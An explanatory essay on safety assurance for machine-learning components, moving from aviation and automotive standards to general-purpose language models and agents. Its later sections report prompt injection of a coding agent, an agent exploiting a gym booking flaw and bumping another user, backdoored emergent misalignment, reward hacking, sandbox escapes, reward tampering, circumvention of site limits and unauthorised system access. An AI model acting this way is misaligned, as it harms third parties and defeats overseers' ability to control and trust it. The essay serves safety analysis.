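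Collins Aerospace took this route with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The function has level D because it only gives advice. Collins sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operational design domain, training data, training procedure and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, recorded in an approved issue paper. The agreement shows that a learned component can get through the existing system, though at a level where a failure has minor consequences.

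An applicant who prefers to argue from the Overarching Properties also has to get agreement for the specific project. The FAA commissioned GE's work on neural networks, but that does not oblige it to accept the resulting arguments.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed characteristics of a trained model for which it expects requirements and evidence, including the expected error, the confidence in each output, the sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of the data. The list defines unintended behaviour as the model's output when the input is *outside* the operational design domain. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which is behaviour that no requirement calls for. If night landings belong to the domain, a wildly wrong estimate at night counts as error in the intended behaviour, and the applicant deals with it statistically. Whether an output counts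 as unintended behaviour therefore depends on where the domain ends. When engineers have forgotten a parameter, as with air temperature in the take-off example, nobody can tell whether an input is inside the domain.

### EASA: guidance now, rules later

EASA is writing general rules first. Its documents have different standing:

- Issue 02 of the concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024. EASA states there that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but it can apply the objectives to an individual project.
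- Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026 and adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.
- The first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, date from 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act.

EASA's proposed rules were still a draft on 10 September 2026. Comments had closed in March, and EASA's responses were pending (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, to fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). It had not yet appeared in September.

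For now, the objectives in Issue 02 are the best guide to what EASA wants, but they don't cover the runway system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only learned components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. EASA also doesn't lower a learned component's level merely because it sits inside a larger system, so an engineer who adds a trusted monitor cannot assume that the network will need less work.

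### The objectives closest to innocuity

Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound limits the gap between a network's average error in development and its average error in service. EASA gives a classic example, which holds with probability 1 − δ for a network trained on n examples:

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which networks of this design can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Suppose d is 10,000 and n is 179,000, about the number of pictures used to train the runway network. The bound is then 0.45, so a network that is wrong on 1% of its training pictures could be wrong on 46% of new ones. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion pictures.

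EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. In the meantime, it points to bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on d. The simplest is √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)], where n is now the number of test examples. With 10,000 independent test pictures and 95% confidence, it is 0.014. Under Objective LM-14, the applicant then checks the promised bound against the test data. The bounds and the check both concern average error on situations like those in the data, so they support only the reading by probability, and only for harms common enough to affect an average.

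Objective LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. The evidence is a set of test cases that includes snow and fog, out-of-distribution inputs, and inputs designed to mislead the network. EASA calls formal methods promising here but notes that they seem limited to local checks.

The nearest thing to Innocuity is a step EASA calls "verification of verification", meant to support confidence that there is no unintended behaviour. Its main objective, LM-16, is: "The applicant should confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete." The evidence includes correct test procedures, justifications for discrepancies, coverage of the requirements, and performance results that cover all *pairs* of parameters in the operational design domain.

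Covering every pair of parameter values takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. With the bins from the VerticalCAS example, the four parameters have 6.1 million combinations, but about 6,000 well-chosen tests could include every pair. However, a test set with perfect pair coverage can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as night, rain and a worn centre line. Even without such a fault, completing LM-16 shows only that the engineers did what they planned, and the plan may not have been good enough to establish that unintended behaviour is absent.

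Two further objectives concern surplus and unfamiliar behaviour. RU-03 applies to a bought-in model and requires the applicant to analyse its unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. This requirement copies the rule for deactivated code. It makes sense for a model with a separate output for each task, which an engineer can disconnect, but a network that uses the same neurons for wanted and unwanted functions has no separate part to disconnect. EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution. This monitoring is a protective feature of the product, so EASA is asking for more than evidence about its development.

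EASA also considers what happens when an applicant moves an approved model, for example to another airport. The applicant can reuse the description of the architecture and the training requirements, but has to repeat the work on data, generalisation bounds, stability and robustness.

EASA commissioned research on how to meet its hardest objectives. The project's final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), describes tests of methods for judging whether data are complete and representative, on tasks that included aircraft damage inspection and collision avoidance. The team had identified more than fifteen factors that influence this judgement, and no method they tested could isolate even a subset of them. The methods helped to structure an assessment but still needed rigorous expert analysis. The report also warns that some measures used in generalisation bounds are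 *negatively* correlated with how well networks generalise, so an applicant who chose a network for its better bound could get one that generalises worse. The report is the contractors' opinion and does not bind EASA.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

The FAA and EASA would both prefer a common standard, as they have for software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, have been working on one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) released a draft for comment on 1 August 2025. That month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

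According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on levels A and B. The draft adds a cycle for machine learning to the usual one for aircraft systems. Developers write requirements for the learned component, manage the data, train and verify the model, and then show that the version on the aircraft's computer still performs like the trained one.

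EASA is mainly concerned that the standard may not be ready in time for its rules. The FAA objects to the content because it thinks the draft emphasizes development processes rather than evaluation of the deployed product. The consultation draft's title began with "Process Standard", which supports the FAA's reading.

### Road vehicles: shrinking the unknown

ISO 21448, the standard behind the automotive approach described earlier, has existed in its full form since 2022. It deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

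| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing | Redesign or restrict the function until the risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | No action needed | Search, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small |

Nobody can test an unknown scenario on purpose, so the manufacturer argues about the bottom right area indirectly. As in the earlier example of an emergency brake, it first sets an acceptance criterion and uses it to work out how far the cars must drive or how many scenarios they must handle. Engineers then look for unknown hazards by simulating random combinations, driving long distances on varied roads, and analyzing what might confuse each sensor. Every hazard they find moves into the known area, where they can deal with it. After release, the manufacturer keeps watching for new hazards.

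The rate at which a fleet meets new kinds of hazardous condition gives some idea of how many remain unseen. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates this rate by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. If a fleet has seen 40 kinds exactly once in 2 million kilometres, the estimate is one new kind about every 50,000 kilometres. If only 20 kinds have been seen exactly once after 10 million kilometres, the estimate is one every 500,000 kilometres. At that rate, if about 1 in 1,000 encounters with a new kind leads to an injury, unknown conditions would cause about one injury per 500 million kilometres.

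The last step is the weakest because a rare kind of surprise may be much more dangerous than the average one. The estimate also fails if the car moves to different roads, or if nobody notices a hazardous condition because nothing happened that time.

ISO 21448 is voluntary, but European law requires something similar. The 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. By the zero-failure bound, showing that rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

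ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same thinking to AI in road vehicles. It covers harm from a model's inadequate outputs, errors in its development and faults in its hardware, and it calls for an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard and has a limited life.

### A safety case for the learned part

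A manufacturer who has to write such an argument can use AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has no regulatory force, though the committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 drew on it. AMLAS divides the work into six stages, each with its own evidence and a template for the matching part of the argument. For the runway network, they might run as follows:

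1. **Scope.** The safety assessment of the aircraft supplies a requirement for the network, such as "do not mislead the steering".
2. **Requirements.** Engineers turn it into something measurable, for example an error below 4 metres in every light condition.
3. **Data.** They specify and check data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and justify their choice of model.
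5. **Verification.** They test it on data that the people who trained it have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They install it, test it in the whole system, and plan for the errors it will still make.

AMLAS requires every piece of evidence to support a stated claim about safety, so a completed checklist is not enough. But all the claims are based on the hazards in the first stage. If the safety assessment overlooked a hazard, the component can still do harm even if every later stage succeeds. GE's premise C1 has the same weakness.

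The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why established safety engineering has trouble with learned components. A safety analysis requires complete and correct knowledge of the system, but the data that specify a learned component are always incomplete. Between the data points, safety depends on the assumption that the component interpolates sensibly. Engineers normally rely on keeping a system inside its domain, but the detector that checks this may also be a learned component that makes mistakes. More fundamentally, novelty detection is imperfect because a network learns to represent only what its training task required, so it may give a new kind of object the same internal representation as a familiar one.

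The National Academies conclude that a system in an open world, where new things keep appearing, must detect them and then be continuously retrained on new data and verified again. The standards do not yet accommodate this cycle well. Each retraining weakens the old test evidence, and EASA's concept paper does not accept models that learn in service.

### Absence, low risk or a sound process?

The documents differ most in what they would have a developer demonstrate:

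| Document | Status in late 2026 | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Accepted standard for ordinary software | No unintended functions, mainly through process evidence |
| FAA issue paper | Agreement for one project | Whatever the FAA and the applicant settle on |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | A sound process, bounds on average error, and monitoring |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, levels C and D only | A sound process |
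| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Acceptably low risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Acceptably low risk, with an argument |
| AMLAS | University guidance | That the component meets its safety requirements |

None of these standards or regulators requires proof that a learned component can never cause harm. The aviation documents come closest in their wording, but they accept evidence of process instead. The automotive documents explicitly allow some risk.

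There is a good case for rules about process. Nobody can measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours before a system enters service, so other evidence is needed. Many dangerous faults also begin as ordinary mistakes, such as wrong labels or installing an old version, which people can catch better with careful records than with tests. An auditor can inspect a process while the product is still changing and compare one supplier with another.

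The objection is that following a process does not show that the product has a property. A supplier can follow a rule exactly and still miss its purpose. For example, EASA advises that the test set should share no data point with the training set. A developer could follow this advice and still split repeat measurements of the same LEDs between the two sets, as probably happened with ADIMA.

Experiments support the objection for learned components. D'Amour and colleagues used one training process to produce 50 classifiers, which differed widely on pixelated photographs. An audit of that process would have given all 50 the same mark. Process evidence describes the networks that a procedure tends to produce, not the specific network installed on the aircraft.

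In practice the FAA and EASA are closer than this dispute suggests. EASA also wants tests of the finished model on the computer that will run it, and the FAA's list of product characteristics includes the completeness of the data, which depends on how the developers worked. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for and how its operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. A developer cannot answer either question with process records alone. At levels A and B, where the two agencies have no agreed standard, the developer has to supply the argument as well as the evidence.

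## Does the argument work for general-purpose AI models?

Aviation and car standards assume that a component has one job, such as estimating a distance, but a *large language model* has no single job. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Many now work as *agents*, using software tools such as a web browser or a command line and taking many steps without a person approving each one. People who install such a model usually want only a small fraction of what it can do, and Innocuity concerns the rest.

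### Almost everything is surplus

Suppose a shop installs a language model to answer emails about refunds. It can also write programs, translate poetry and imitate a letter from a bank, none of which is in the shop's requirements. In the earlier navigation program, engineers could name the thirty-four unused library routines and show that nothing called them. Nobody has a list of a language model's unused abilities. These abilities have no separate code, and a customer can activate any of them by asking.

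The harm set is no easier to write down. A runway network's estimate is harmful if it is far enough from the truth, but whether a sentence does harm depends on who reads it. Instructions for opening a lock without a key can help a locksmith or a burglar. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on how people use it, so any protection built into the model has to suit every use. They also think it should perhaps have stronger assurance than a component with one function, because many applications will rely on it, even though it seems harder to assure.

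Classifying outputs still gives a complete list of failures, "no output" and "harmful output", but the second category is now enormous. If a model picks each word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000, it can produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different replies of 200 fragments. Engineers can consider kinds of harm instead. In a traditional hazard analysis, they go through the outputs and ask what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need further prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is offensive". These prompts help engineers think of hazards, but engineers can't use them to show that they have thought of every hazard.

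### Inputs that people choose on purpose

The probability of harm, p, is an average over the situations that occur in service. Snow falls regardless of which pictures a network will misjudge, but some users of a general-purpose model deliberately look for requests that produce a harmful answer. Suppose that 1 wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safety training. One randomly worded request then has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, while a user who runs a script with 20,000 independent wordings has an 86% chance of getting at least one, and can then publish the wording that worked. Forecasts of a model's worst behaviour have the same weakness when they assume that later requests will resemble the tested ones.

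An agent also takes in text from strangers. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports on a test of a programming agent from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When a researcher asked the agent to summarise a web page, it ran an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed. The operating conditions of such an agent include anything anyone might write on a page it could open.

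Harm can also arise without an attacker. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another person from a waitlist. It would still have passed a test of whether it could book a class.

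### A model that cannot do the harm

If engineers can list neither the behaviours nor the inputs, they can still argue that a particular harm is beyond the model's abilities. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) gave an early statement of this *inability argument*, that a system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. For example, a model that cannot find software flaws is innocuous with respect to break-ins that depend on finding them, whatever anyone asks it to do. The argument therefore still holds under a distribution shift, and even when a user searches for harmful requests. But it covers only the named harm, so the same model may still insult a customer.

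Clymer and colleagues describe three other arguments, which become more important as AI grows more powerful. Developers can argue that control measures prevent the harm, that the system behaves well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers assess it as safe.

Evaluators cannot let a model attempt a real catastrophe, so they test easier tasks or individual steps. If the model fails these despite good tools, careful instructions and many attempts, it would presumably fail at the full task too. For example, if an attack on a company takes ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, assuming the steps are independent and the model cannot retry them.

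At 80% per step, the attack succeeds 11% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore make a nearly impossible attack quite likely. Even a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't incapable of the attack if someone can make 1,000 attempts, because the chance that at least one succeeds is then more than 60%. The argument can also stop holding without any change to the weights, if somebody connects the model to a better tool.

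*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments for the most capable models would probably rely on the models' inability to cause harm, and that developers would need other arguments once their models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Reviews from 2026 show that this change is under way. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model was not capable enough. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

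In June, METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still considered the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend of earlier models. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

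In a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the danger that a model might itself take harmful actions in high-stakes settings. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

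The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but redacted nothing. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the finding of low risk will hold only for a limited time, because its main support would not apply to a more capable model.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Once a model is able to do harm, engineers need evidence about what it will do. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a request for code was answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave *misaligned* answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans,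 while the original model gave none.

In a control experiment, the training requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

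Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. None of the learning schedules they tried left the model clearly better aligned while teaching the narrow task equally well. However, the original model's internal activations on a question helped predict how well aligned its answers would be after the narrow training. Testers could use such predictions to choose which questions to test, but not to put an upper limit on the misalignment they might miss.

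These experiments used deliberately bad data, but ordinary training can contain flaws with similar effects. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The model can learn *reward hacking*, getting the score without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company rolled back three days of training because a model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

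To see how far this could go, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of a *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several released models misbehaved less. An earlier Anthropic experiment had a similar result. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on real coding tasks hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to.

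A much smaller share of tasks is flawed in normal training than in the experiment with 80 flawed tasks. But when Anthropic reviewed its production training tasks in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% for problems, including broken tasks, wrong settings and opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Unrequested behaviour has also reached real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of case:

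- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

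Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. In most of them, Claude met an obstacle and worked around it. Developers want an agent to persist when a program fails to compile, so they can't remove persistence as a surplus function. The agent has to recognise which obstacles it should not work around.

### Trusted layers or combined evidence?

Testing alone cannot support strong assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a learned component well enough to provide the remaining confidence. They therefore want to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler layers that engineers can assure, an approach they call the *dependability* perspective. The opposing *trustworthiness* perspective bases assurance of the model itself on careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Real arguments can fall anywhere between the two,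 depending on how much they rely on the model's own good behaviour.

Bloomfield and Rushby take assurance to mean a justified claim that failures will stay below some limit, so an improvement is not enough by itself. A model that used to give a harmful answer to 1 request in 100 and now does so for 1 in 10,000 is much safer, but this doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in a million. They speculate that existential risks might require a limit of one in a trillion, a thousand times stricter than the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure. They compare training a model on another model's feedback to a fox guarding the henhouse, but concede that such techniques seem rather effective.

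Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach becomes weaker as the model becomes more general. A guard needs well-defined safety requirements to recognise an error, and engineers get those requirements from a specific function. For general-purpose models, they therefore rely more on *resilience*, the ability to recover from failures and learn from them. They don't think resilience applies directly where a failure would be irreversible or too serious to accept.

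Developers of general-purpose models combine several kinds of evidence instead. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reviewed the capabilities, behaviour and safeguards of Claude Opus 4. They concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a catastrophe. They found their general evidence insufficient, so they also analysed the most likely pathways to such a catastrophe one by one.

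Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others draw on experience with earlier models, the training process, alignment tests, and safeguards such as monitoring. The seventh claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, has the same role as GE's premise C1, because the other claims may not cover a route to catastrophe that nobody thought of.

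Combining evidence helps because monitoring can catch behaviour that earlier tests missed, and studies of training can find a cause to remove before the model goes into service. The experiment with 80 flawed tasks identified such a cause, which an external guard could not have done. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic described agents that, in test scenarios, altered records or hid a code change. Developers can measure specific failures like these and build safeguards against them.

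But the different kinds of evidence can fail together. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass the alignment tests and hide abilities in the capability tests. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its case. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the published alignment tests.

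Large amounts of monitoring data can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

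Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. The second rate is more relevant because it covers only security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to cause this kind of harm.

The developers' approach works best for harms that are common enough to observe and mild enough to correct, such as an agent submitting forms it shouldn't. A company can find these in its transcripts, trace them to a cause and measure whether a change made them rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best for severe harms from a component with a well-defined job, where a guard can check every output. Neither works well for a general agent that could cause severe harm, because engineers can't define a guard for everything it does and can't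 safely wait for its worst failures in order to learn from them. So far, much of the assurance against severe harm from general agents has come from their limited capabilities.

### Can permissions turn a general model into a bounded component?

Developers can make a general model easier to guard by restricting what it may do. In the refund example, the shop could let the model read every email but have ordinary code accept only three answers from it: refund, refuse, or pass the email to an employee. The code could also limit refunds to €50 each and €2,000 a day. Even an attacker who gained full control of the model through an email could then cost the shop no more than €2,000 a day in refunds, though the shop might also refuse some genuine claims. Like the braking rule in run-time assurance, this limit holds for any weights and any future version of the model.

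The restricted model is also less useful. It cannot explain a refusal, answer a question about delivery or offer €60 when that would be fair. If the shop lets it write its own replies, customers get better service, but the harm set again includes making false promises, insulting customers and revealing other customers' addresses. An employee could approve each reply, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

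Restrictions reduce a model's usefulness less when an independent program can check the result. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it does not matter how a model produced a plan, a schedule or a piece of code if conventional tools can verify it. When a tool finds an error, the model can use the error report to try again. The check may fail if a design is too original for the tool to analyse, such as an asymmetrical aeroplane that an aerodynamic simulator cannot handle. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest confining a model to documents supplied with the request. This makes the model less likely to invent content, though it may still misread the documents.

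Some agent permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read private messages, open strangers' web pages and send data out could follow an instruction hidden in a page and send the messages to an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three permissions prevents this attack, but many ordinary tasks need all of them. To book a gym class, an agent may have to use a private login, read the gym's website and submit a form.

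If the booking system had enforced a more precise permission, letting the agent change only its own user's bookings, the agent could not have changed the other gym member's place on the waitlist. But the user does not control the gym's software, and a flaw in that software let the agent exceed its permissions. An agent restricted to websites with reliable access controls would be safer, but it could not help with many of the tasks people want a general agent for.

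Limits also need enforcement from outside the model. Anthropic asks outside testers to state the boundaries of a security exercise in every prompt, with instructions such as "You should not access the internet." These instructions may prevent misunderstandings, but the model can still disregard them, so they don't bound the harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents the evaluations from affecting real websites, but also makes it harder to learn how the models behave on them.

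Even enforced limits may fail if the model is capable enough. A runway network cannot search for a flaw in the partition that separates it from other programs, but a model with strong hacking skills might find one. Anthropic cites OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability, and now asks outside testers to have the model try to break out of a sandbox, under close supervision, before they use it for security tests. The case for containment therefore includes an inability argument, that this model cannot escape from this sandbox, and engineers must repeat it for each more capable model.

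A sandbox also cannot contain work that people take out of it. A programming agent may have no internet access and no way to affect other computers, but its users may run the code it writes on their own systems without checking it. The code then has whatever permissions they give it.
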